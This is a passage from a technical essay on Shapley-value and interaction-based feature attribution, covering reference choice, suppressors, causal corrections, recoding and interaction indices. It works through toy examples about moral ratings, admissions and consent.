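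A score's sign can change with the reference even when the model contains no reversal. If we keep the reference source at 0.75 and raise the reference pleasure from 0.5 to 1, the score for pleasure goes from −0.1 to +0.025, because the act now has less pleasure than the reference, and in this context less is better. The same can happen in a linear model. In the table, however, only the source changes between the two references, so both scores average the effects of the same increase in pleasure. Since one average is positive and the other negative, the increase must raise the output in some contexts and lower it in others, which is a reversal in the model. But neither score by itself shows which side pleasure is on in the actual act.

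### Choosing a reference for a moral judgment

The Shapley formula does not specify which reference to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains credit scores by comparing applicants with others who passed, and acknowledges that its ways of choosing those others do not follow from the Shapley rule. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely contains a neutral reference point. For long texts, *Shapley in Context* (2026) considers an empty text a natural reference, or an earlier document if the aim is to explain how a company's risks have changed. An empty text seems a poor reference for moral judgments because it doesn't describe a morally neutral act, and a model's rating of it may be arbitrary.

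A better reference point is the alternative the reader has in mind. If the reader wants to know whether a torturer's enjoyment made his act worse, that alternative is the same torture carried out with indifference. It is something else he could have done if the question is whether he should have acted at all. Comparing his act with an average over many unrelated acts doesn't answer either question.

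The reference also has to make sense as a description. An indifferent torturer has no pleasure, so there is no answer to how much of his pleasure comes from pain, and any number an auditor enters for b is arbitrary. The choice of reference can also favour one side of a moral dispute. Innocent pleasure is a natural reference for someone who thinks pleasure counts in favour of an act by default, but a critic who rejects that view could fairly ask for a different one. It would then be better to publish the scores against both references than to average them.

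Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report additive attributions:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a decision |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling for display |
| 3 | The reference case or population |
| 4 | The value function (interventional, conditional or another) |
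| 5 | The path, or the way of sampling sets of features |
| 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies |
| 7 | Approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds |
| 8 | Whether the scores change after randomising the model's weights or the training labels |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness to the model and a measure of stability |
| 10 | Known ways in which the method can fail in this setting |

The first four items matter most here because each can change a score's sign. The checklist lets a reader reproduce a score but does not require calculating it against a second reference, so a study could complete all ten items for the innocent reference without showing that the sadistic one reverses the sign.

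### Features that correct other features

Correlations in the data can also give a feature an unexpected sign. Suppose an exam mark is the sum of a student's ability and the benefit of coaching, and coaching is unrelated to ability. The best estimate of ability is the mark minus the benefit of coaching. Coaching then has a negative weight, even though coaching alone doesn't predict ability.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such a feature a suppressor, because it improves predictions without being predictive itself. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use age to adjust the reading. In another, a feature unrelated to the outcome shares noise with a useful one. The best weight for the unrelated feature is negative if the noise in the two features is positively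 correlated and positive if it is negatively correlated, so its sign reflects only how the noise is related. They list Shapley values, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that can give suppressors nonzero scores.

A feature can also count one way in the data and the other way in the model. Suppose that ability and coaching are each 0 or 1, that the mark is their sum, and that ten students apply:

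| | Coached | Not coached |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 3 applicants, mark 2 | 2 applicants, mark 1 |
| Not able | 2 applicants, mark 1 | 3 applicants, mark 0 |

A model that subtracts coaching from the mark identifies the able applicants without error. Able applicants make up 50% of all applicants but 60% of those who were coached, so knowing only that an applicant was coached raises the model's expected output by 0.1.

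Half of the applicants with a mark of 1 are able, but none of the coached ones are, so learning that an applicant with this mark was coached lowers the expected output by 0.5. Learning about the coaching before the mark raises the expected output by 0.1. The conditional Shapley value of coaching is the average of these two effects, −0.2. Everyone with a mark of 2 is able, so learning about the coaching after the mark changes nothing, and the conditional value for a coached applicant is the average of +0.1 and 0, which is +0.05. The conditional value changes sign between the two applicants even though the model always subtracts coaching. The interventional value is −0.5 for both.

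*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that suppressors can mislead readers even in linear and generalised additive models, which are supposed to be simple enough to read directly. In slides presented in 2026, Clark and colleagues identify two kinds of suppressor in a model that predicts deaths from MIMIC-IV hospital records. A "classical" suppressor carries no information about mortality on its own. A "negative" suppressor is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction, as with coaching.

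Their remedy, PatternGAM, keeps the shape of the curve that the model learned for each feature but rescales it according to how that curve alone relates to the outcome, so a classical suppressor's curve should become flat. On a benchmark with known answers, PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods. Because it considers features one at a time, it misses information that only a combination of features provides, as in an exclusive-or.

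### Collider bias and the causal correction

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) try to keep the combinations and remove the misleading signs. They trace the problem to colliders, which are variables with two or more causes. The exam mark is a collider because both ability and coaching raise it. Once we know the mark, evidence for one cause is evidence against the other.

In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. By their formula, a patient with a reading of 140 has a probability of diabetes above 90% after 60 units of carbohydrate and below 3% after 100 units. Carbohydrates therefore get negative Shapley values when intake is high, and a careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. In a second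 simulated example, a high body mass index got a negative score, although by itself it was associated with a higher risk.

Their correction changes how the method treats the other features. A conditional Shapley value treats them as observed. The corrected value, cc-Shapley, treats them as if someone had set them by intervention. Its basic term is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the outcome, Xⱼ is the feature of interest, and do(S) means setting the features in S to given values. These terms get the same weights as in the Shapley formula. If an examiner wrote down a mark of 1 regardless of performance, the mark would reveal nothing about ability. Coaching would then raise the expected ability by 0.1 whether or not we knew the mark, so its cc-Shapley value is +0.1 for every coached applicant. In the diabetes example, carbohydrates get zero. Body mass index gets a positive score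 when it is high.

Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on real measurements of eight proteins, predicting the level of one, PKA, from the other seven. One of the seven, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA when considered alone. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley kept the positive association.

The data alone are usually not enough for the correction, because someone has to state which variables cause which and assume that no hidden factor influences several of them. For the coached applicant with a mark of 1, the same ten records give the mark a cc-Shapley value of −0.25 if abler students seek out coaching, and −0.3 if coaching makes students able. Algorithms can recover the causal order in special cases, such as linear relationships with noise that is not normally distributed, but Martin and Haufe expect that it will often take expert knowledge.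 The method also has to fit two models for each feature in each context, and its scores need not add up to the difference between the model's output and the average. With coaching at +0.1 and the mark at −0.25, the total is −0.15, but the output is 0.5 below average.

Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, study a related method that sets every feature by intervention, including the one of interest. The method needs a causal graph and an equation for each variable. When hidden common causes are possible, users also have to check that the data can determine the effects of interventions. Witter and colleagues prove that checking each feature separately is enough, so d features need only d checks instead of up to 2^d. But Martin and Haufe point out that this method would give every feature in the breakfast example a score of zero, since changing a patient's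 breakfast or glucose reading does not change whether the patient has diabetes.

The correction may matter less for moral ratings than for diagnoses. Diabetes raises glucose, but a person's rating of a described act does not cause the features in the description. Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley and conditional Shapley values are the same if the features cause the outcome, the outcome does not cause the features, and nothing else causes both.

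Their method describes the process that produced the data, not a particular trained model, so it cannot replace an audit of the model. It gives coaching +0.1, while the model lowers its estimate by 1 for every coached applicant. Haufe and colleagues argue similarly that a high score for a protected attribute does not necessarily show that a model "uses" it for prediction, because the model may only be removing variation related to the attribute from other features. That is a fair warning about what a score shows about the data, but it is a weak defence of the model, because if two applicants both have a mark of 1 and only one was coached, the coached one gets a lower estimate because of the coaching. The adjustment improves accuracy, but that does not settle the moral question of whether it is fair.

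### Finer and coarser descriptions

Scores also depend on how the features represent a case. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* tests this on American census data. In one experiment, the researchers left an income-prediction model unchanged and grouped ages into 12 bands only for the explanation. For one person, age fell from first to fifth in importance. When they retrained the model with each new grouping, age moved by as much as 20 places in the ranking for some people. With a model of public health insurance, putting Black and White people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, though the scores still reproduced the predicted outcome for about 98% of people. A company could use such groupings to hide discrimination. The researchers measured the size and rank of scores, not changes of sign.

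Recoding can change a sign too. In the pleasure example, let p = a(1 − b) be the innocent part of the pleasure and q = ab the sadistic part. Then 2a − 3ab becomes 2p − q, which is additive. For the act with a = 0.9 and b = 0.75, p is 0.225 and q is 0.675. With a reference of a = 0 and b = 0, the two codings give:

| Coding | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| amount and source of pleasure | amount +0.79, source −1.01 | −0.225 |
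| innocent and sadistic pleasure | innocent +0.45, sadistic −0.675 | −0.225 |

Both rows use the same model, act and reference. In the first row, pleasure seems to count strongly in favour of the act. In the second, the scores for the two kinds of pleasure add up to −0.225, so pleasure as a whole counts against it.

Coding innocent and sadistic pleasure separately removes the reversal, because innocent pleasure always raises the rating and sadistic pleasure always lowers it. An atomist would say that these were the real reasons all along. An auditor does not need to decide whether that is true, but does need to know that "pleasure" may combine two considerations with opposite effects, much as a merged racial category can combine groups that a model treats differently.

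Dividing features more finely does not always help. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) simulates a feature and a near copy that differs from it by at most 0.1. The model learned nearly opposite curves for them, so they were equally important separately but had almost no importance as a pair. A reader could mistake this for a conflict between two considerations when the output hardly depends on either. Grouping them reveals the cancellation, but the group's score has to be calculated separately. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, which sorts credit data into six groups, explains that a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values. A group score is also less specific, so a positive score for revolving credit does not show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance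 or a low limit.

### Changing the feature in the model

An auditor can test whether a reversal is in the model by changing the feature directly while holding the other inputs fixed. Starting from the actual case, the auditor moves the feature a short way in each direction, then farther, and records the outputs. The auditor then repeats the procedure in a case where the suspected condition is different. If increasing the feature raises the output in one case and lowers it in the other, the reversal is in the model.

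| Scores with opposite signs | Effect of more of the feature | Source of the sign change |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, against the population: +0.35 when b = 0.25 and −0.04 when b = 0.9 | raises the rating when b = 0.25, lowers it when b = 0.9 | the model |
| Pleasure when b = 0.75: −0.1 against a reference of a = 0.5 and +0.025 against a = 1, with the same source | lowers the rating | the reference |
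| Coaching, conditional scores: +0.05 for a mark of 2 and −0.2 for a mark of 1 | lowers the estimate for both applicants | correlation in the data |

If the direct effect is the same in both cases, the auditor can recalculate the scores with one fixed reference and interventional replacement. For coaching, this gives −0.5 for both applicants, which shows that the sign change came from conditional replacement. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) divides each feature's importance across a whole dataset into a standalone contribution and the parts due to interactions and to dependence between features. These scores measure how much a feature helps to predict an outcome, so they cannot show which side the feature is on in a single case.

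The direct test can require inputs that never occur. No applicant can have a mark of 2 without coaching. Given that input, the model would return 2, although ability is never above 1. A different model could give 1 to everyone with a mark of 2, fit all ten records equally well, and not respond to coaching at that mark. We cannot tell from the records which model is in use. Sarpong and Commey also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on realistic cases but appeared unbiased on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. Results from inputs that could really occur therefore deserve more weight.

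Changing an input is also different from changing the person it describes. If we change "coached" to "not coached" for an applicant with a mark of 1, the model's estimate rises from 0 to 1. But if the same applicant had never been coached, the mark would have been 0, and the estimate would have stayed at 0.

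## Methods that attribute effects to combinations of features

An auditor who suspects that the source of a pleasure changes whether it counts for or against an act can check by running the model on a few altered acts. Without that suspicion, the auditor has to search through combinations of features, and a case with 20 features contains 190 pairs. Interaction indices score each pair, and sometimes larger sets, so a reversal can show up in an explanation even if nobody was looking for it.

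### The second-order difference

As before, v(S) is the change in output from the reference when the features in S have their actual values. The second-order difference for features i and j, in a context T made up of other features, is:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the effect of i when j is present minus the effect of i when j is absent. It is zero if j does not change the effect of i in that context.

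The mostly sadistic act (a = 0.9, b = 0.75) has only two features, so T must be empty. The difference, measured against the population, is the interaction of −0.3 that the Shapley value divided equally between pleasure and its source. An explanation can now list the interaction separately, with +0.2 for pleasure, −0.375 for its source and −0.3 for the pair, which sum to −0.475.

This list shows the reversal, which the Shapley value of +0.05 did not. Adding the pair's score to pleasure's own score gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, the in-context effect. For any act, pleasure scores 0.5(a − 0.5) and the pair scores −3(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5). The pair's score outweighs pleasure's when b is above 2/3, which is exactly where more pleasure starts to lower the rating. The Shapley value changes sign only at b = 5/6.

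The reader has to do this sum because the pair's score alone doesn't show which feature has reversed. The same −0.3 applies to the source, whose effect goes from −0.375 to −0.675 and so stays negative.

Pair scores also show the cancellation in the admissions formula. The woman rejected by department d = 1 had Shapley values of 0 for gender and 0 for department. When the pair gets its own score, the values are +1 for gender, +1 for department and −2 for the pair. Her gender counts in her favor when her department is unknown and against her (1 − 2 = −1) once it is known.

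The letting agent's decision is a harder case. For the accepted student with a good guarantor and a good income, the Shapley value, standalone effect and in-context effect of being a student are all zero. The pair scores are +1/4 for student and guarantor, −1/4 for student and income, and 0 for guarantor and income. Being a student makes the guarantor matter more and the income matter less, and these changes cancel in every score for being a student on its own.

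### Additive models with interaction terms

The scores for the sadistic act are also the terms of a formula. We can rewrite f = 2a − 3ab as

f = 0.25 + 0.5(a − 0.5) − 1.5(b − 0.5) − 3(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

The first term is the average output, the next two depend on one feature each, and the last depends on both. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.75, they are 0.25, +0.2, −0.375 and −0.3. A generalised additive model with pair terms has this form, with a constant, a curve for each feature and a surface for each chosen pair. People can still read it, since a surface can be drawn as a heat map.

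Pair scores can completely describe a model that has no interactions among more than two features. Enouen and Liu credit Bordt and von Luxburg with linking Shapley-style scores to additive models when features are independent, and they extend this link to correlated features.

When features are correlated, the choice of replacement method also affects pair scores. One example is a model that subtracts coaching from the mark, applied to the coached applicant with a mark of 1. Under conditional replacement, coaching alone scores +0.1, the mark alone scores 0, and the two together score −0.5, so the pair score is −0.6. This suggests a strong reversal, but the model is additive and has none. Interventional replacement gives a pair score of 0. Enouen and Liu note that indices built on conditional replacement cannot separate features that work together in the model from features that carry overlapping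 information. An auditor studying the model should therefore use interventional replacement for pair scores too.

### Four ways to extend the Shapley value

With more than two features, the second-order difference can vary with the context, so an index has to average it. The Shapley interaction index uses these weights:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ over all T ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

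The Shapley interaction index gives every size of context the same total weight, as the Shapley value does. It equals the Shapley value for single features and extends to larger sets through higher-order differences. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that linearity, symmetry and the dummy property are not enough to determine the index uniquely. Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive condition that is natural for studying polarity: the score for a pair of features i and j must equal i's score when j is always present minus i's score when j is always absent.

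However, the index does not satisfy efficiency, because the Shapley values already sum to the total before the pair scores are added. For the sadistic act, the Shapley values of +0.05 and −0.525 sum to the total of −0.475, and adding the pair score of −0.3 gives −0.775. Three other indices restore efficiency in different ways.

k-SII, also known as n-Shapley values, keeps the Shapley interaction index for the largest sets it reports and adjusts the scores of smaller sets. If it stops at pairs, each feature gets its Shapley value minus half the scores of all the pairs it belongs to. Pleasure gets 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2.

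The Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature its standalone effect and assigns everything else to pairs. Each pair's score is an average of the second-order difference, weighted towards small contexts. Under the index's extra condition, interaction distribution, interactions larger than the index reports are assigned entirely to the largest sets it does report.

Faith-Shap uses regression to choose scores so that, for every set S, the scores of the features and pairs inside S add up as closely as possible to v(S). It weights the sets as Kernel SHAP does, which makes the match exact for the empty set and the full set. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index of this regression type that meets all four of the Shapley value's conditions.

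| Index | Score for a single feature | Efficiency | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Shapley value | no | recursive condition |
| k-SII | Shapley value minus half its pair scores | yes | largest sets keep the Shapley interaction index |
| Shapley-Taylor | standalone effect | yes | interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | coefficient in a weighted regression | yes | best fit to every v(S) |

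The second column applies when each index is limited to single features and pairs. All four indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy property. Tsai and colleagues regard the recursive and distribution conditions as less natural than the original ones and prefer to require a good fit. That is a reasonable requirement for a summary, but a good fit does not guarantee that the sign of each coefficient is meaningful, as a model with only three features can show.

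### How stopping at pairs can invent a polarity

Suppose a model accepts a patient's consent only if it is informed, voluntary and given by a competent adult. Each of these three features is 0 or 1, and the output is their product, x₁x₂x₃. If all three are present in the case being explained and absent in the reference, v is 1 for the full set and 0 for every smaller set, so adding a feature never lowers the output.

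The Shapley value of each feature is 1/3. For any pair, the second-order difference is 0 if the third feature is absent and 1 if it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two contexts equally, so its value for each pair is 1/2. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so its k-SII value is 1/3 − ½(1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6.

Faith-Shap gives the same numbers, using a weighted regression. By symmetry, every feature gets the same score e and every pair the same score p. Efficiency requires 3e + 3p = 1, so p = 1/3 − e. Sets of one feature and sets of two have equal weight here, and v is 0 for all of them, so the regression minimises e² + (2e + p)², which equals e² + (e + 1/3)². The minimum is at e = −1/6, which makes p = 1/2.

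Shapley-Taylor gives each feature its standalone effect, which is 0. It weights a pair's interaction by 2/3 when the third feature is absent and by 1/3 when it is present, so each pair gets 1/3.

We can compare the indices by adding up their scores for each set and setting the result beside the model's actual behaviour:

| Features present | Actual v | k-SII and Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
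| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A k-SII or Faith-Shap explanation would suggest that being informed counts against the validity of consent by itself and in favour of it in combination with other features. A polarity reversal would look the same, but this model has none. The score for being informed alone is negative because single features and pairs cannot reproduce a function that stays at zero until all three features are present. Faith-Shap spreads the unavoidable error evenly and has a total squared error of 1/6, against 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor, but it achieves this better fit by giving a feature the wrong sign.

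The problem persists in longer conjunctions. For a product of ten features, k-SII gives each feature −0.4 and Faith-Shap gives each about −0.15, while Shapley-Taylor still gives 0.

Shapley-Taylor can give a pair of features a misleading sign. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people who may work on a task. A team of one achieves nothing. In larger teams, each member adds 1, but each pair of members subtracts 0.1 through friction, so the full team achieves 5.5. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody achieves anything alone, and divides the 5.5 among the 55 pairs, at +0.1 each. The positive score suggests that people work better together, although in any team that already has two members, two more people together add 0.1 less than the sum of what each would add separately. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the payoff.

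So neither rule for distributing large interactions gives scores whose signs are reliable. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that Faith-Shap scores for sets of up to k features are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions among more than k features. In the consent example, adding a score for the triple solves the problem, because all three indices then give the triple 1 and everything else 0. An auditor can also check a suspicious sign without any index, by running the model once at the reference and once with only that feature switched on. In the example, these two runs show that being informed has a standalone effect of 0.

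### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Two other methods give the sadistic act different scores even though it has only two features. For comparison, both use the average act as the baseline:

| Method | Pleasure | Source | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | +0.05 | −0.525 | −0.3 | −0.775 |
| k-SII, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap | +0.2 | −0.375 | −0.3 | −0.475 |
| Integrated Hessians | +0.125 | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.475 |
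| Archipelago | none | none | −0.475 | −0.475 |

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives pleasure a score, and the second splits that score into the part due to pleasure and the part due to its source. The scores are complete, but they assign only half of the interaction to the pair and the other half to the two features individually. As a result, pleasure's score plus the pair's score is −0.025, while pleasure's in-context effect is −0.1. The sum changes sign at b ≈ 0.72, slightly later than pleasure's effect in the model does.

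The method also needs the function's slope to change smoothly. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) point out in *How does this interaction affect me?* that it does not apply to functions built from ReLUs, the common network units that return zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such functions consist of linear pieces, so the slope of their slope is zero almost everywhere.

Tsang and colleagues object to difference-based scores in general. If a review calls a film "bad" and "awful", either word alone lowers the predicted sentiment, but adding the second lowers it only a little more. The second-order difference is therefore positive, and Shapley-Taylor gives the pair a positive score even though both words are negative. Archipelago, the method Tsang and colleagues propose, scores a set by its joint standalone effect, v(S), which is negative for this pair.

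Readers are likely to take a positive score the way the objection says, but the two kinds of score measure different things. Archipelago's score shows which side a combination is on. The second-order difference shows how two features change each other's effect, which is what a search for reversals needs. Archipelago's score of −0.475 for the sadistic act does not show that pleasure would count in the act's favour if it came from a different source.

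Archipelago does use second-order differences to choose its sets. It squares the difference for each pair, averages the result over two contexts (the actual case and the baseline), and merges overlapping pairs until the sets are disjoint. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. Once the sets are disjoint, their scores sum to the total. They also meet Tsang and colleagues' Set Attribution condition, which requires that in x₁x₂ + x₃ the pair gets the value of x₁x₂ and x₃ gets its own value. According to their proofs, neither Shapley-Taylor nor Integrated Hessians meets this condition.

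The two-context shortcut assumes that actual features do not interact strongly with baseline features. This is plausible when the baseline is a row of blank words, but much less so when it is another act with moral features of its own.

### Shapley residuals and Shapley Sets

An auditor who only wants to know whether a single score can be trusted can use Shapley residuals, which Kumar and colleagues designed as a warning. They draw each set of features as a corner of a cube and join two corners if the sets differ by one feature. Each edge where feature i is added gets the effect of adding i in that context, and every other edge gets zero. They then choose numbers for the corners so that the differences along the edges match these values as closely as possible. The Shapley value of i is the number at the full set minus the number at the empty set, and the residual is the mismatch left on the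 edges. The residual is zero if and only if the feature has the same effect in every context.

With two features, the length of the residual is half the size of the pair's score, so it is 0.15 for the sadistic act and 1 for the rejected woman. In the occupancy model, light had a score near zero for readings around 320, but the residuals for these cases were large. A reader who saw both the score and the residual would know that light was not irrelevant in these cases.

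A residual can also be computed for a set of features. In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero, every feature has a Shapley value of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). The residual is zero for x₁ but not for x₂ or x₃. It is also zero for the set {x₂, x₃}, so those two features interact only with each other. A residual covers every context, whereas a Shapley-Taylor score for a small set can miss an interaction that appears only when another feature is present.

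A residual's length does not show whether an effect reversed or only grew. Under conditional replacement, the residual also depends on correlation in the data. In Kumar and colleagues' linear model, x₁ + 3x₂, the residuals rise in proportion to the correlation between the features. They say nobody has yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) splits a model's features into the smallest groups whose effects add up and gives each group one score, so it does not divide credit between features that interact. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), x₁ gets 1 and {x₂, x₃} gets 2. These are the Shapley values the groups would have if each were a single feature. The search for groups tests whole blocks of features at once and splits a block only if it finds an interaction, so the computation grows roughly as d log d for d features.

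In a test on three formulas with seven features each, Shapley Sets made no errors, while the Shapley value's average errors ranged from 0.335 to 1.143. The test favors Shapley Sets because Sivill and Flach define the right answer for a feature as the value of its whole group, which is what their method reports. The grouping also depends on a threshold for how large an interaction must be to count, and they found the conditional version especially sensitive to that threshold.

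When a feature's effect reverses with context, scoring the feature and its context together removes the misleading individual score but doesn't show the feature's effect in that context. The rejected woman, for example, would get a score of 0 for gender and department together. The grouping is still useful because the auditor can learn from it that gender's effect can't be interpreted without knowing the department. But in a model where all the features interact, such as x₁x₂x₃, the only group contains every feature, and its score is the output to be explained.

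### The cost of scoring combinations

Computing an exact interaction score for an arbitrary model requires v for every set of features, which means about a million sets for 20 features and a billion for 30. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit for residuals at 20 to 30 variables. The number of scores also grows with the number of features. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

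Decision trees are an exception because each leaf contributes its value to v(S) only if S contains certain features and lacks certain others, and a rule of that kind has a simple formula for its interaction scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to calculate exact scores for ensembles of trees. The time for each score is proportional to the number of nodes. Two features that never occur on the same path from root to leaf have an interaction score of zero. A lender whose model consists of trees therefore can't justify reporting only single-feature scores on the grounds that interaction scores are too hard to compute.

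Attributing effects to combinations of features in language models requires approximation, and recent methods rely on most combinations having no effect. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) introduced *SPEX*, which handles about 1,000 features. It writes the model's output for a partly masked text as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. Each term adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on whether the number of masked words in its set is even or odd. If only a few terms are large, SPEX can identify them by using carefully chosen masks, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

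Kang and colleagues' running example is a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX assigns the effect to the two words as a pair. On three datasets, SPEX reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature methods. Kang and colleagues also applied it to a variant of the trolley problem. They acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the model's interactions are not sparse.

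SPEX needs around 20,000 model runs for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains boosted trees to predict the model's outputs, and reads the terms off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The reduction in runs depends on a further assumption that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large term for a pair comes with large terms for its members. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature from a large term were also large terms.

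Hierarchy fails when a feature's effects cancel out across contexts, which is also when single scores are most misleading. The term for a single feature is half the size of its average effect over all contexts, each weighted equally. For the woman rejected by department d = 1, the effects of gender are +1 and −1, so gender's term is zero. Department's term is also zero, and only the pair has a nonzero term. Boosted trees choose one split at a time, and neither feature appears useful as the first split. This hardly matters with two features, but among hundreds of words the trees could easily miss the pair. Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirm that the trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy.

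Thies and colleagues build on ProxySPEX with ProxySHAP, which also trains trees on the model's outputs but extracts the interaction scores from the trees exactly. It can then correct the scores by estimating what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an established regression method, and it scales beyond 1,000 features. The correction usually helps with fewer than 30 features. With more features or larger combinations, it can add more noise than it removes, so Thies and colleagues recommend it only when the model can be run many times.

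Another approach replaces the trees with a tensor network, a compact way to store a large table of numbers. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) report that it runs 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ with similar accuracy. The scores are exact for the network but not for the original model. If the network's error is at most ε for every set of features, a Shapley value can be wrong by up to 2ε and a pair's score by up to 4ε, and the bound doubles with each feature added to the combination. With ε = 0.05, a pair whose true score is −0.3 could be given a score anywhere from −0.5 to −0.1.

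*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026), a version for graphs such as molecules, needed as few as 50 model runs to produce Shapley values with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. Cosine similarity is not very sensitive to errors in small scores. For example, the lists (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.04) have a similarity of 0.99, even though the second feature's score is positive in the first list and negative in the second.

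The faithfulness scores for SPEX and ProxySPEX have a similar weakness. They measure how well an explanation predicts the output for randomly masked texts, which are typically missing half their words. An explanation can score well on these texts and still be wrong about the complete text.

These methods are therefore better at finding candidate pairs of features than at determining the signs of their interactions. Once a candidate pair has been found, four runs of the original model are enough to calculate its second-order difference in the actual context with a single reference: one on the complete case, one with only the first feature replaced, one with only the second replaced, and one with both replaced. The same four outputs show whether either feature's effect changes sign when the other is replaced.

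## Telling reversal from switching off and from substitution

An interaction score measures how much two features change each other's effect, but doesn't identify the kind of change. A negative score can mean that one feature reverses the other, that one switches the other off, or that either makes the other unnecessary. Oh gives two models in which switching off and substitution produce the same score.

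### The same score from opposite rules

Both models have two features, each independently present in half the population. One model returns 1 if at least one feature is present (an OR rule), and the other returns 1 only if both are (an AND rule). Keeling's everyday examples fit these rules. A promise or kindness is reason enough to give to homeless people, but only a trenchcoat and a badge together identify the secret agent. Suppose that a gift would both keep a promise and be kind, and that a stranger in the pub has the coat but no badge. The expected outputs are:

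| What is known | OR: promise and kindness | AND: coat but no badge |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| promise, or coat | 1 | 0.5 |
| kindness, or missing badge | 1 | 0 |
| both facts | 1 | 0 |

The interaction score is −0.25 for both the gift (1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75) and the stranger (0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25). But the promise makes no difference because kindness is already enough, while the coat makes no difference because a condition is unmet.

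The scores for the promise and the coat don't distinguish the cases either, since each has a standalone effect of +0.25, an in-context effect of 0 and a Shapley value of +0.125. The cases differ in the effect of the other feature. Kindness alone raises the expected output by 0.25, and the missing badge alone lowers it by 0.25.

### Four model runs and six labels

Oh's method uses this extra measurement, and it doesn't need to know which other feature is involved. For each reference case drawn from the population, it runs the model on four inputs:

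1. the case being explained
2. the same case, with the feature's value taken from the reference case
3. the reference case, with the feature's value taken from the case being explained
4. the reference case itself

The in-context effect is output 1 minus output 2, and the standalone effect is output 3 minus output 4. Output 2 minus output 4 is the effect of the remaining features. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect, which treats all the other features as a single block. Oh averages each quantity over 100 or 200 reference cases and then goes down a list of rules until one applies:

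| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | neither the standalone nor the in-context effect exceeds a threshold | an input the model ignores |
| standalone | the interaction effect is no larger than the threshold or a tenth of the larger of the two effects, whichever is greater | any feature of an additive model that has an effect |
| reversed | both effects exceed the threshold and have opposite signs | pleasure in the mostly sadistic act |
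| amplified | the in-context effect is larger than the standalone effect | gender, for a woman in department d = −1 |
| redundant | the remaining features push the output the same way as the standalone effect, by at least half the size of the interaction effect | the promise |
| gated | none of the above | the coat |

All size comparisons use absolute values. The threshold is the smallest effect the user considers relevant, and Oh sets it by default to a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. To check how stable a label is, the method resamples the reference cases 300 times and reports how often the most common label came up.

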